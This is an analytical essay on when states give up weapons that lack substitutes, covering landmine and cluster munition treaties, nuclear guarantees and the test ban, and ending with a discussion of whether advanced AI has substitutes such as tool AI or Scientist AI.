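The withdrawals are weaker evidence that mines are irreplaceable. Estonia left the treaty with no plans to acquire mines, so by leaving it kept that option open and showed unity with its neighbours. NATO's promise of collective defence was not enough of a substitute for any of the five countries that left, including Finland, which joined the alliance only in 2023. But Norway, another NATO member that borders Russia, stayed in the treaty. Its Russian border is short and remote, so it may need mines less than Finland does.

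Tamar Gabelnick, the campaign's director, points out in The National that Lebanon joined during a conflict, which counts against the idea that danger always destroys such restraint. Still, the main threat to Lebanon in recent years has been Israeli air power, against which minefields are little use, so Lebanon probably gave up less by renouncing them than Poland would have. The treaty still binds 162 states, and its members have destroyed more than 53 million mines. So far it has broken down under pressure mainly among states that fear a Russian ground invasion, which is consistent with the modest conclusion.

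### Cluster munitions

A cluster munition is a bomb, rocket or shell that scatters small bomblets over a wide area. It works well against airfields, artillery batteries and soldiers in the open. Often 5 to 15 per cent or more of the bomblets fail to explode, and these remain a danger to people afterwards, much as mines do. In 2008, 94 states signed a treaty banning these weapons.

The ban on cluster munitions exempts some weapons that would otherwise fall under it. Australia, for example, made sure that it could keep an artillery shell that releases two submunitions designed to find and hit tanks. Such weapons must meet strict conditions, including having fewer than ten submunitions and a device that makes them self-destruct. The exemption leaves members a substitute for cluster munitions in attacking tanks, but not in covering a whole field with explosions.

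Lithuania became the first state to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Its parliament voted to withdraw in July 2024, and the withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025. The defence minister argued that Russia was using these weapons and that a country preparing to defend itself should not announce which weapons it would not use. Lithuania had never owned cluster munitions, but under threat it decided that it might want them.

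The United States never joined the treaty, but American law restricted exports of cluster munitions that left more than 1 per cent of their bomblets unexploded. In July 2023 President Biden used a national-interest exception to send Ukraine artillery shells of this type. He explained that Ukraine was running out of ammunition and the United States was running low on ordinary shells too. Officials described the transfer as a temporary measure until factories could make more ordinary shells.

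In this case, ordinary shells were a working substitute, but as with Germany's synthetic nitrates, there weren't enough of them. They could have served much of the same purpose, although Ukraine preferred to have both weapons. The shortage was enough to overcome American restraint, and more shell factories in 2021 might have done more to preserve that restraint than another declaration.

Some armies have developed a better replacement. The United States now makes a guided rocket that sprays an area with metal fragments instead of bomblets, so it leaves no unexploded bomblets behind. Scharre and Lamberth note that the treaty has influenced even non-members such as the United States, which changed its cluster munition policies. As with CFCs, people began looking for a substitute partly because others had condemned the original. But a guided rocket costs far more than a shell, so an army in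 a long artillery war can't fire it as freely.

Humanitarian groups argue that armies can use alternatives to cluster munitions and that bomblets will endanger Ukrainians long after the war. Ukraine accepted that risk on its own land, and its judgement is hard to call careless because Russia was already firing cluster munitions there. People in Laos, where American bomblets still kill decades later, might weigh that risk differently.

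### Counting the cases

Individual cases can be picked to suit an argument, so it helps to look at a larger set. Scharre and Lamberth list 44 attempts at restraint, from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to the treaty on cluster munitions. They record the outcome of each but not whether the weapon had a substitute, so the classification in the next table is not theirs. A weapon counts as unique if it could do something of military value that no other available weapon did nearly as well.

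The table leaves out three ancient rules with unknown results and three modern agreements with mixed or limited success. It counts an agreement as a failure if Scharre and Lamberth describe it as short-lived or collapsed.

| Type of weapon | Restraint held or mostly held | Restraint failed or lapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Unique capability | 7 | 9 |
| Doubtful | 7 | 2 |
| No unique capability | 12 | 1 |

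The nine failures in the first row are the bans or limits on crossbows, English firearms, bombing from balloons, bombing undefended cities, submarines (twice), large warships, missile defences and conventional forces in Europe. The seven successes are Japan's near-abandonment of firearms and six agreements on nuclear weapons. The doubtful cases include gas, germs, mines, cluster munitions and anti-satellite weapons. In the last row, the one failure is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, weapons that the United States and Russia could largely replace with missiles launched from ships and aircraft.

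More than half of the attempts to restrain a unique weapon failed, compared with one in thirteen for other weapons. This large difference supports the conclusion that unique weapons are harder to restrain, but not that they are impossible to restrain, since seven attempts held.

But four of the seven limits did not take the capability away. States that stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere could still test them underground, and states that kept nuclear weapons out of space and off the seabed still had missiles and submarines. Limits on the size of the American and Russian arsenals left each country with thousands of warheads. The other three are Japan's limits on firearms, the nuclear-free zones and the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. Japan had hardly any foreign or domestic enemies for most of the 250 years in which it did without guns, so its restraint faced little pressure.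 England, by contrast, limited guns to the wealthy in 1523 and lifted the limit twenty years later, when it went to war with France.

Some of the failures were also limits that left a state with part of the capability. Dividing all sixteen cases in this way gives the following result:

| What the restraint did to the unique capability | Held | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Took it away from at least some states | 3 | 6 |
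| Left its owners with much of it | 4 | 3 |

The numbers are tiny, but they fit the idea that people accept a cap more readily than the loss of something they can't replace.

Scharre and Lamberth's account suggests that three of the twelve limits failed because they were unclear or hard to follow: the submarine rules, the ban on bombing undefended cities and the 1980 rules on mines. The mine rules are the best example, because they were complicated and armies could break them one minefield at a time. Bombing partly fits, since crews could not reliably tell where their bombs would land. Submarine captains knew what the rule required and broke it because obeying put them at too great a disadvantage. Unclear or difficult rules are therefore probably the better explanation for one failure and part of another.

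Rivals outside the agreements explain more of the failures. The United States left the missile defence treaty because of North Korea and Iran, which the treaty did not bind. Russia and the United States both complained that the treaty on intermediate-range missiles did not cover China, although Russia had also been violating the treaty. In *Challenges of Weapon Technology Limitation, 1874-2021* (2021), Ford, a former American arms control official, describes a similar problem between the world wars. After Japan abandoned the naval limits in 1936, the remaining agreements covered mostly powers that didn't much fear one another. In 1927 Britain and the United States had failed to agree on cruisers partly because each wanted more of them against Japan. A rival outside an agreement makes restraint riskier for everyone inside it, even when the weapon has a fairly good substitute.

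These counts are only a rough check. Hindsight can bias this classification too, and moving three or four cases would change the results considerably. The sixteen cases are also not independent tests, because submarines appear twice among the failures and six of the seven successes with a unique weapon involve nuclear weapons. The results also depend on the date chosen. The missile defence treaty lasted thirty years before it failed, and Scharre and Lamberth rated the treaties on mines and cluster munitions as generally successful in 2022, before any state had left them. Reclassifying both would change the doubtful row to five successes and four failures, although it would be harsh to call a treaty with 162 members a failure.

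The list also includes only restraints that somebody attempted. Nobody has called a peace conference to abolish the rifle or radar, presumably because no army would agree to do without them. If governments rarely try to ban the weapons they can least spare, the list leaves out many cases in which restraint would have had almost no chance, and it probably understates the failure rate for unique weapons.

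## Nuclear weapons and the difference between advantage and benefit

A weapon gives a state a relative advantage, which consists in being ahead of a rival and disappears if both sides give the weapon up. The state therefore loses less by giving it up if its rival does the same. A medicine provides an absolute benefit, so a patient who gives it up stays just as ill even if everyone else goes without it. Even if neither technology has a substitute, a ban can reduce the need for the weapon but not for the medicine.

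### How a ban can replace a weapon

Suppose two hostile states, A and B, each decide whether to build a new weapon. In each cell of the table, the first number is the outcome's value to A and the second is its value to B.

| | B does not arm | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A does not arm | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A arms | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B doesn't arm, A gets 4 by arming and 3 by holding back. If B does arm, A gets 2 by arming and 1 by holding back. Arming is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So they both arm and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back.

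A promise not to arm doesn't solve this, because each side can still gain by breaking it, but inspections might. Suppose inspectors have a probability p of catching a state that cheats early enough for the other state to arm as well. The cheating state gets 2 if it is caught and 4 if it isn't, or 4 − 2p on average. This is less than the 3 it would get by keeping its promise if p is greater than one-half. But if being the only armed state were worth 10 instead of 4, p would have to be greater than seven-eighths to make cheating worse than keeping the promise. Verification therefore has to be more reliable when a weapon would give a bigger lead.

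Now suppose the two states are deciding whether to ban a medicine that is worth 3 to any country that has it. Each state gets 3 by allowing it and 0 by banning it, whatever the other does. Perfect inspections would prevent cheating, but they would not give either government a reason to want the ban.

Under Premise 2, demand for a technology remains when nothing else provides its benefits. If a weapon's main benefit is to keep a country from falling behind a rival, the rival's verified restraint provides much the same benefit, so it can be a political substitute for the weapon even if there is no technical one.

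The economist Thomas Schelling explained this kind of problem in a 1973 essay, *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*. Few professional ice hockey players wore helmets at the time, even after a blow from a stick gave one player a serious brain injury in 1969. Many thought a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. One player told Newsweek that it was foolish not to wear one, that he didn't because the others didn't, and that nobody would mind if the league made them all do it. The league required helmets for new players from 1979. Referees could see who complied, and the league could punish anyone who didn't. States have no comparable authority above them, and they can hide weapons more easily than a player can hide that he isn't wearing a helmet.

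Schelling also asked how many people must hold back before they are better off than if nobody had. With two enemies, it takes both. With three nuclear powers, it may take all three, because a state that cuts its arsenal to match one rival could fall behind the other. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armes nucléaires* (2026) reports that the United States and Russia own about 86 per cent of the world's estimated 12,187 warheads, and that China had around 600 in 2024, up from just over 200 in 2020. In October 2026 President Trump said China would catch up within five years, and that this was a pity because he would like to denuclearize. China has refused three-way talks and says the two larger powers should cut their arsenals first.

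Few weapons provide only a relative advantage. During the Cold War, NATO planned to use nuclear weapons first if it could not stop a Soviet invasion of West Germany by other means. If both sides had scrapped their nuclear weapons, NATO would still have faced Soviet tanks. Pakistan is in a similar position against India's larger army. For the weaker side, protection from a stronger army is an absolute benefit of nuclear weapons, and a ban would remove it even if nobody cheated.

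Governments considered a verified ban on nuclear weapons as early as 1946. AI Safety Fundamentals' collection of excerpts, *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, describes that year's American plan, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. A new United Nations authority would have owned every mine, refinery and factory that produced material for bombs, and would have inspected civilian plants. Many officials and much of the public took the plan seriously because they expected atomic bombs to destroy cities in the next major war. But the United States wanted working controls before it gave up its bombs, and the Soviet Union wanted the bombs gone first. The Soviet Union was also building its own bomb, which it tested in 1949.

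### Japan without rivals

A relative advantage is worth little to a state that has no rival. Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603 to 1868, may be an example.

Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese armies were using them by the thousand. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin argued that Japan deliberately went back to the sword. The shoguns licensed gunsmiths, concentrated them in a few places and ordered fewer guns. Perrin credited this partly to the samurai, who disliked a weapon that let a farmer kill a trained swordsman. He had nuclear weapons in mind, and wanted to show that a society could turn back from an advanced weapon.

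Historians have disputed much of this. Lords kept guns in their armouries, and both sides used them in the Shimabara rebellion of 1637–38. Farmers also kept guns, under licence, to drive boar and deer from their crops. David Howell, a historian of Japan, describes the gun in this period as largely a farm tool. On this view, the Japanese kept their guns but stopped improving them and fighting large battles with them, mainly because the wars had ended.

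Scharre and Lamberth count Japan's neglect of guns as a success for restraint, but Japan faced no serious rival between 1615, when the shogun defeated his last domestic rivals, and 1853, when American warships arrived. Japanese lords then quickly bought modern rifles and artillery, and used them against each other in the civil war of 1868. The neglect of guns lasted about as long as the lack of rivals, as one would expect if guns gave mainly a relative advantage.

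### The states that kept the bomb

The behaviour of nuclear powers mostly fits the argument that irreplaceable weapons are hard to give up. Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. All have kept them since first building them.

Nuclear-armed states have refused legal limits on using their nuclear weapons. Watts finds that the law of war has specific rules for gas and germs but none for nuclear weapons. States rejected proposals to cover nuclear weapons in the Geneva Conventions of 1949. When governments updated those conventions in 1977, France and Britain declared that the new rules applied only to conventional weapons. Several countries without nuclear weapons, including West Germany, Canada and Italy, made similar declarations. They were NATO members that relied on American nuclear weapons for protection,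 so a limit on those weapons would have weakened their defence.

In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that using nuclear weapons would generally violate the law of war, but it could not decide whether it always would. The United States had conceded that the general principles of the law of war applied to nuclear weapons, including the rule against attacking civilians indiscriminately. Watts concludes that the nuclear states would not accept a specific rule on weapons that offered a unique military advantage, even though those weapons could annihilate humanity.

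Other states have since written such a rule for themselves. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted in 2017, bans possessing, using or threatening to use such weapons. UA.News' *First conference to review nuclear weapons ban treaty opens at UN* (2026) reports that the treaty had 75 parties by the end of November 2026. None of the nine nuclear states or the NATO members has joined. The ban has therefore attracted states that had no nuclear weapons and did not rely on an ally's.

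Even the milder limits have weakened. Scharre and Lamberth counted the caps on American and Russian arsenals among the successes of arms control, but the last of them, New START, expired in February 2026. The president of the UN General Assembly, quoted by UA.News, said this left no binding limits on strategic arsenals for the first time since 1972.

South Africa is the only state to have built nuclear weapons and then given them up. It secretly made six bombs, dismantled them around 1990 and disclosed the program in 1993. This seems to contradict the strong conclusion that no state can forgo such a technology, but South Africa disarmed as the pressure to keep the weapons was disappearing. Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola, the Cold War was ending, and the white government was about to lose power and may not have wanted its successors to inherit the bomb. The case is evidence that a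 state can give up nuclear weapons, but not that it would do so while it still felt threatened.

### Why so few states have it

In 1960 John F. Kennedy, then a presidential candidate, warned that 10, 15 or 20 nations might have a nuclear capability by the end of 1964. In March 1963, as president, he feared there could be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, although far more could now build them. Phillips says in *Securing guarantees*, a dissertation on alliances and nuclear weapons, that the reasons for this slow spread are not well understood.

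Part of the gap may exist only because Kennedy's forecast was poor. He worried about how many countries could build a bomb, but many of them had no enemy against whom it would help. Still, by most counts, around thirty states have at least explored a weapons programme, so several must have changed their minds or failed.

In AI Safety Fundamentals, Rosenthal and Stern say that the most difficult step in making a bomb is getting highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Suppliers therefore restrict exports of enrichment and reprocessing equipment, and international inspectors check that countries don't divert material from civilian plants. These controls slow a state down without reducing its desire for a bomb. Rosenthal and Stern call secrecy and denial "waning assets" because industry spreads and technology becomes easier to get. North Korea, one of the poorest countries in the world, tested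 its first bomb in 2006.

Fissile material also accounts for most of the expense. The wartime American programme cost about $2 billion, around nine-tenths of which went on building factories and producing the material. A modern state could spend much less by copying known methods, but it might face sanctions, lose fuel for its reactors or provoke an attack. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007. These expenses and risks can therefore explain why a state with a mild interest in the bomb gives it up, but they explain less about a state that fears for its survival.

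Another possible reason is that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The bomb should be less attractive to a government that thinks it could never use it. Price and Tannenwald, who make a similar argument about gas, think that moral revulsion helped to produce this record and that fear of retaliation does not fully explain it. The United States did not use nuclear weapons in Korea or Vietnam, though neither enemy had any. But public support for the norm against using nuclear weapons may be weak. In a 2017 survey experiment by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, most Americans approved of a hypothetical nuclear attack on an Iranian city to save the lives of American soldiers. The norm also doesn't prevent a state from wanting the bomb to deter others.

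Of the explanations, only security guarantees offer a substitute in the sense of premise 2. Baillie (2018) describes an American promise of nuclear retaliation as a substitute for an ally's own weapons. Whether the ally believes the promise depends on how it judges American capability, interests and resolve.

In *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, Bleek and Lorber (2014) compared many states statistically and studied South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s. They concluded that a security guarantee significantly reduces a state's inclination to seek nuclear weapons. In a separate study, Narang found that states with more precise and institutionalized alliances with a nuclear power were less likely to pursue their own weapons, and also spent less on defence. The lower spending suggests that these states felt safer and were not only obeying an ally's orders.

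Such comparisons are hard to interpret because guarantors choose whom to protect. The United States may give its firmest promises to the countries in the greatest danger, which would want the bomb most, and the statistics would then understate the effect of guarantees. They would overstate that effect if it prefers governments that already share its views on nuclear weapons, as it may. Guarantees can also increase support for nuclear weapons. In a survey experiment in Britain, a credible American guarantee made people more willing to invest in British nuclear weapons because they feared it would draw them into an American war. Britain already has such weapons, so this is only indirect evidence about states deciding whether to build them.

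South Korea's history shows how guarantees and coercion can work together. In 1971 the United States withdrew about 20,000 of its troops, and President Park Chung-hee began a secret weapons programme and arranged to buy a French plant for separating plutonium. The substitution argument predicts this response to a weakened guarantee. When the Americans found out, they did more than reassure Park. They pressed France and South Korea to cancel the sale and warned Park that he was endangering the whole alliance. South Korea dropped the plant in 1976.

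*Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (Gerzhoy 2015) finds coercion in West Germany's case too. West Germany promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its own territory and joined NATO the next year, but its leaders kept looking for a way to get them. In 1957 and 1958 they secretly discussed a joint project with France and Italy, until Charles de Gaulle ended it. West Germany signed the nuclear non-proliferation treaty only in 1969. Gerzhoy argues that a security guarantee may not be enough, and that the protector may also have to threaten to abandon its ally.

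American protection was an imperfect substitute for a West German bomb. West German leaders evidently doubted that an American president would risk New York to save Hamburg, so the United States had to threaten to withdraw its protection if they pursued a bomb. The threat worked only because the protection was still valuable. West Germany would have lost it long before its own bomb was ready, with Soviet troops next door. An imperfect substitute can therefore support restraint if pursuing the original technology means losing the substitute before the technology is ready.

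In *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* (2014), Monteiro and Debs say that only very powerful states, and weak states without an ally's ironclad guarantee of protection, have found the bomb essential to their security. They also stress that a state's enemies may attack before its bomb is ready. A powerful state can deter such an attack alone. A weak state may need an ally strong enough to protect its programme but not reliable enough to make the bomb unnecessary. This helps explain why the weakest and most isolated states, which might want the bomb most, have rarely got it.

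Some states gave up pursuing nuclear weapons without a formal security guarantee. Sweden worked on a bomb for about twenty years after the Second World War and stopped in the 1960s, although it was neutral and close to the Soviet Union. Its leaders had reason to expect American help in a war, and its armed forces wanted the money for conventional weapons. That expectation may have been close enough to a guarantee, or the Swedes may have decided that a few bombs would make them a target. A statistical comparison that counts only written alliances could miss both of these explanations.

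### Guarantees under strain

If guarantees are an important reason for restraint, states that lose faith in them should become more interested in the bomb. Three recent cases test this.

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 strategic warheads remained on Ukrainian territory. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to attack it. They also promised to go to the UN Security Council if anyone attacked or threatened it with nuclear weapons, but none of them promised to defend it. The last warheads left in 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022.

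Ukraine gave up nuclear weapons it could not readily use, because Moscow controlled the launch codes and Ukraine would have needed time and money to take over the weapons and maintain them. In return, it got compensation, including fuel for its reactors, and a promise that stopped short of a commitment to defend it. Ukraine's experience probably makes other governments less willing to accept such a promise.

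Ukraine has been under extreme pressure since 2022 and has not built a bomb. President Zelensky made the substitution argument in October 2024, when he said that Ukraine would need either nuclear weapons or an alliance such as NATO. He then said that Ukraine was not building nuclear weapons. It has reactors but no plant for enriching uranium or separating plutonium, and it depends on Western governments that would strongly object. Its restraint seems to result more from these material obstacles and this dependence than from its need for security having been met.

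South Korea does have an American guarantee, but North Korea can now threaten American cities, so a US president would take a greater risk by honouring it. In a 2025 poll by the Asan Institute, a research organization in Seoul, about three-quarters of South Koreans supported their country having its own bomb. TSN's *В США начались внезапные ядерные испытания*, a Ukrainian news report from October 2026, says that doubts about American guarantees are leading both South Korea and Japan to openly consider nuclear weapons of their own.

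The polls probably overstate how many South Koreans would accept the consequences of building nuclear weapons. When the Korea Institute for National Unification, a government research institute, asked people in 2023 about sanctions, the loss of the American alliance and other possible consequences, support for nuclear weapons fell well below half. In April that year, South Korea reaffirmed its commitment to the non-proliferation treaty, and the United States agreed to consult it more closely about nuclear planning. Talking about a bomb may have helped South Korea get a better security guarantee. Phillips argues more generally that proliferation can strengthen great powers' commitments. In November 2025 the United States also agreed to support steps towards civilian uranium enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea, which could one day make a weapon quicker to build.

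Poland and its neighbours have mostly looked for another guarantor or a stronger guarantee. In March 2025 Donald Tusk, Poland's prime minister, told parliament that the country should consider options involving nuclear weapons and welcomed talks with France about extending French protection. President Andrzej Duda asked the United States to station nuclear weapons in Poland. That July, Britain and France said that they could coordinate their nuclear forces and that any extreme threat to Europe would prompt a response from both. TSN reports that Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, has begun confidential talks with President Macron about deterrence.

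Lithuania has gone further, making a preliminary decision in October to lift its constitutional ban on hosting nuclear weapons, according to The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Warns Lithuania Lifting Nuclear Arms Ban Risks Escalation* (2026). Hosting an ally's weapons, which Lithuania would not own or control, is still a way of strengthening a security guarantee.

Germans had already discussed building their own bomb after Trump's first election. *Keine Atombombe, Bitte* (Kühn and Volpe, 2017) argued against it but described how Trump's doubts about NATO had revived an old idea. Two treaties forbid Germany to have nuclear weapons, so building one would mean breaking or leaving both. French and British protection would be easier to arrange, but their arsenals are much smaller than the American one, and a Polish government might wonder whether France would risk its own destruction to defend Poland.

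These debates partly support the guarantee explanation. Interest in nuclear weapons rose as confidence in the United States fell, and most of the governments involved tried to repair or replace the guarantee before considering a bomb. None of them had openly started a weapons programme by November 2026. That may be because they still trust the United States enough, or because the cost, the treaties and the risk of attack would stop them anyway. These reasons can't be separated while the American guarantee remains in place. A clearer test would come if the United States ended an alliance and the ally had several years to react.

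### Replacing nuclear tests

Security guarantees can replace a state's own bomb. The nuclear powers also found a substitute for testing, which they had long thought essential to keeping their weapons.

States carried out more than 2,000 nuclear explosions before 1996, over half of them American. The 1963 treaty stopped its members from testing in the atmosphere, underwater and in space, but the nuclear powers kept developing weapons through underground tests, as IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) explains. The Soviet Union held its last test in 1990, the United States in 1992, and France and China in 1996. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans every nuclear explosion, opened for signature in September 1996. Africanews' *La Namibie accueille un exercice international contre les essais nucléaires* (2026) counts fewer than a dozen tests since then. India, Pakistan and North Korea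 carried them out, and the latest confirmed by outsiders was North Korea's in 2017.

Designers used nuclear tests to develop new warheads, to learn how nuclear explosions work and sometimes to check that old weapons still worked. When the United States stopped testing, it needed another way to maintain confidence in its stockpile, so it began the Stockpile Stewardship Program in the mid-1990s.

The programme studies parts of a nuclear explosion separately. Scientists in Nevada use chemical explosives to crush small amounts of plutonium. The treaty allows these experiments because they don't start a self-sustaining chain reaction. X-ray machines photograph the inside of mock warheads as they implode. At the National Ignition Facility in California, lasers squeeze hydrogen until it fuses, as it does in a thermonuclear weapon. Scientists then use supercomputers to combine these results with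 data from the old tests and predict how a complete warhead would behave. The directors of the weapons laboratories report every year on whether the United States needs to test again.

Stewardship, the substitute for testing, was expensive. The Clinton administration planned to spend about $4.5 billion a year on it, and the laser facility alone cost around $3.5 billion, roughly three times the original estimate. By 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, was spending about $19 billion a year on weapons. Around $3 billion of this went to the research, computing and experiments that largely replace tests. The rest went mainly to maintaining and rebuilding weapons, and the United States would have had to pay for much of that work even if it had continued testing.

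Critics thought that the stockpile stewardship programme could not fully replace nuclear tests. When the US Senate rejected the test ban in 1999, by 51 votes to 48, opponents argued that the only way to be sure an ageing warhead would work was to detonate one, since the computer models relied on tests of younger weapons. They also worried that the last designers with experience of testing would retire, and that the United States could not confidently introduce a truly new design. The concern about ageing has weakened since a panel of independent scientists found in 2006 that the plutonium cores of most American warheads should last at least a century. The concern about new designs is still partly justified, and the laboratories try to avoid the problem by basing new warheads on parts and designs they tested before 1992.

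Simulation also can't replace a test explosion as a political signal. India and Pakistan tested in 1998 partly to show each other and their own citizens that they had the bomb.

As with CFCs, the restraint came before most of the substitute was ready. The United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, but the National Ignition Facility's laser didn't open until 2009, and only in 2022 did the facility first get more fusion energy from its fuel than the lasers delivered to the target. The United States could wait because in 1992 it already had working warheads and data from more than 1,000 explosions.

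The substitute therefore works much better for the United States than for its rivals. China carried out only 45 tests, and a country with little test data can't check its computer models as well. *Experts* (Losey, 2025) quotes specialists who say that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and have a chance to catch up. The test ban thus prevents countries from gaining a relative advantage through new tests and helps the United States keep the lead it already had.

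The test ban is in some danger despite this. Kommersant's *Что такое ДВЗЯИ* explains that 188 states have signed the treaty and 179 have ratified it, but that it can't enter into force until all 44 named states ratify it. Only 35 of them have done so. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified it. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

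In October 2025 Trump ordered officials to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) points out that he gave the order to the Department of War, which doesn't test warheads, and that later statements by his vice-president and defence secretary didn't clarify whether he meant explosions. In 2026 his government accused China of secretly conducting a very small nuclear test in June 2020. *The CTBT at 30* (2026), a speech by the head of the Arms Control Association, an American group that supports the test-ban treaty, says that nobody has independently confirmed the accusation and that the seismic data are inconclusive.

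On 30 September 2026 the United States detonated chemical explosives underground in Nevada. NNSA (2026) says the purpose was to improve detection of small nuclear tests. Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar* reported that Washington had still not said clearly whether it would resume nuclear explosions. In November Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's envoy to the International Atomic Energy Agency, said it would be too optimistic to rule out a return to testing and that Russia would respond if another country tested, according to El Comercio's *Rusia advierte contra la reanudación de pruebas nucleares en el mundo*.

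The treaty's monitoring stations may miss very small tests or mistake them for earthquakes or chemical explosions. But a country that cheats would learn less from a small test than from a large one, so the chance of catching it does not have to be as high to deter it. Still, suspicion can damage the ban even if nobody is cheating, since a government that believes its rival is testing has less reason to hold back. The treaty allows inspectors to visit a suspicious site at short notice, but only once it enters into force. About 250 experts practised such an inspection in Namibia that November. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reports that the two governments are talking about visiting each other's nuclear sites. If these visits include the old test grounds, they could help settle accusations that seismic data alone cannot.

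## Does advanced AI have a substitute?

Premise 4 of the substitutes argument is that advanced AI has no close substitute. The main reason Barnett and colleagues give is that they expect AI to raise productivity in almost every part of the economy.

Barnett and colleagues also have to rule out an obvious substitute, AI that helps people work without replacing them. To clean rooms, for example, an employer could give a cleaner a vacuum or a robotic arm, or buy a humanoid robot that cleans the whole room alone. A cleaner with better tools still has to be in the room, but a factory could build a thousand robots that clean a thousand rooms at once with nobody present. The researchers think the same is true of virtually every job.

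A simple formula shows how much the remaining human effort matters. Suppose AI does a share s of a job k times as fast as a person, and the person does the rest at the old speed. The worker's output is then multiplied by

1 / (1 − s + s/k)

If AI does 80 per cent of a worker's job ten times as fast, the worker gets through about 3.6 times as much. Even if the AI's share took no time, the worker could do only five times as much. If just 5 per cent of the job needs a person, the limit is twenty times. An owner of fully automatic machines faces no such limit and can keep adding machines without hiring anyone. Tools that assist workers can therefore supply large gains for a while, but they become a worse substitute for full automation as the machines improve.

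However, a technology can have a very wide range of uses and still have a substitute for most of them. For every job that people do today, the substitute for advanced AI is to keep paying people to do it. Suppose a cleaner with a vacuum cleans 16 rooms a day for a wage of 100, and a robot cleans 16 rooms a day at a cost of 20. Without robots, a hotel chain with 1,000 rooms would pay 5,000 more a day, but it would still have clean rooms. But if advanced AI were the only way to find a cure for a patient's disease, paying more people would not help.

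Premise 4 is therefore too simple. Human labour can substitute for advanced AI in most of its likely uses, but it is expensive and limited in supply. The total cost of relying on it could still be enormous, because the extra cost of using people instead of AI would add up across the whole economy.

### Three possible bans

Which substitutes are available also depends on what the ban covers. A ban on all AI would take away spam filters, machine translation and software that reads medical scans. People managed without most of these thirty years ago, but they have since arranged their work around them. Hardly anyone proposes such a ban. Scharre and Lamberth think that even a ban on all military uses of AI is probably infeasible, because the technology is widely available and has many civilian uses. They think states might still agree to restrict particular military uses.

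A ban on systems that replace workers would leave employers with workers and the tools that help them. This substitute works well unless there are too few people to do the work, as in a hospital that can't find enough nurses. The ban would also be hard to define. The same model can draft letters for a clerk or do the clerk's whole job, so the law would have to control how employers use a model as well as which models companies may build.

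The third option is to stop training systems more capable than the present ones. In March 2023 an open letter organized by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, called on laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No major laboratory did so. Under such a pause, current users would keep the systems they have and lose only improvements they might have had. Nobody can measure that loss in advance, and people who expect the next models to cure cancer will think it much greater than people who expect slightly better spreadsheets.

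### Four proposed substitutes

Drago thinks AI that assists people could compete with AI that replaces them. He expects workers whose jobs are at risk to pay for anything that keeps them employable. There are more such workers than firms trying to automate, so companies that sell to workers would have more customers and could improve their products faster. He compares this to solar power becoming cheaper as it spread. But he thinks people can buy these tools only while they still earn money, so the market could disappear if automation gets far enough first.

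Drago wants developers to build three things in particular:

- models that are loyal to one person, know that person's work and can act for them;
- cheap models that small groups can run on equipment they control;
- narrow systems that outperform people in a single field, as AlphaFold does in predicting the shapes of proteins.

Of these, narrow systems are the best substitute, because they could supply many of the medical and scientific benefits that Barnett and colleagues expect from general AI. Personal models would mainly change who gets the income. If an accountant's model does the accounts and the accountant collects the fee, the work is still fully automated. Cheap local models could also spread the income, but they would make any limit on AI harder to enforce, just as machine makers in Belgium made Britain's export ban harder to enforce.

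Part of Drago's case is also out of date. In October 2025 he could point out that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, were still unreliable, while tools that assist people were already useful. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra for complex professional projects. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the model scored 5.2 points more than GPT-6 Astra on a test of multistep professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Drago admits that he can't guarantee his approach will work, and says that Mechanize can't guarantee its own either.

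Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, thinks the main danger comes from combining a high degree of autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he proposes allowing "tool AI", which lacks at least one of the three, such as a protein model that is highly intelligent but narrow, or a driverless car that is autonomous but does only one job. He would enforce this by limiting developers' computing power and imposing stricter legal liability for systems that combine all three.

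Tool AI could help a great deal in medicine, engineering and teaching while leaving a person in charge. It would not provide the unsupervised general labour that employers want if they are trying to automate whole jobs. Users also have a reason to turn tools into agents. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that an AI that can act is more useful than one that only advises, since nobody has to carry out its advice, and that it can learn more from the results. In 2023 programmers put GPT-4 in a loop in which it set itself tasks and attempted them. It usually did this badly, but the change took very little code. A rule that permits general tools and forbids general agents would have to prevent such changes.

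In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, and his colleagues propose a system they call Scientist AI. One part would generate theories that could explain a set of observations. The other would use those theories to answer questions, giving probabilities when several theories fit the evidence. The system would have no goals of its own and take no actions. For example, a researcher could ask which of ten molecules was most likely to block a virus, then test it in a laboratory.

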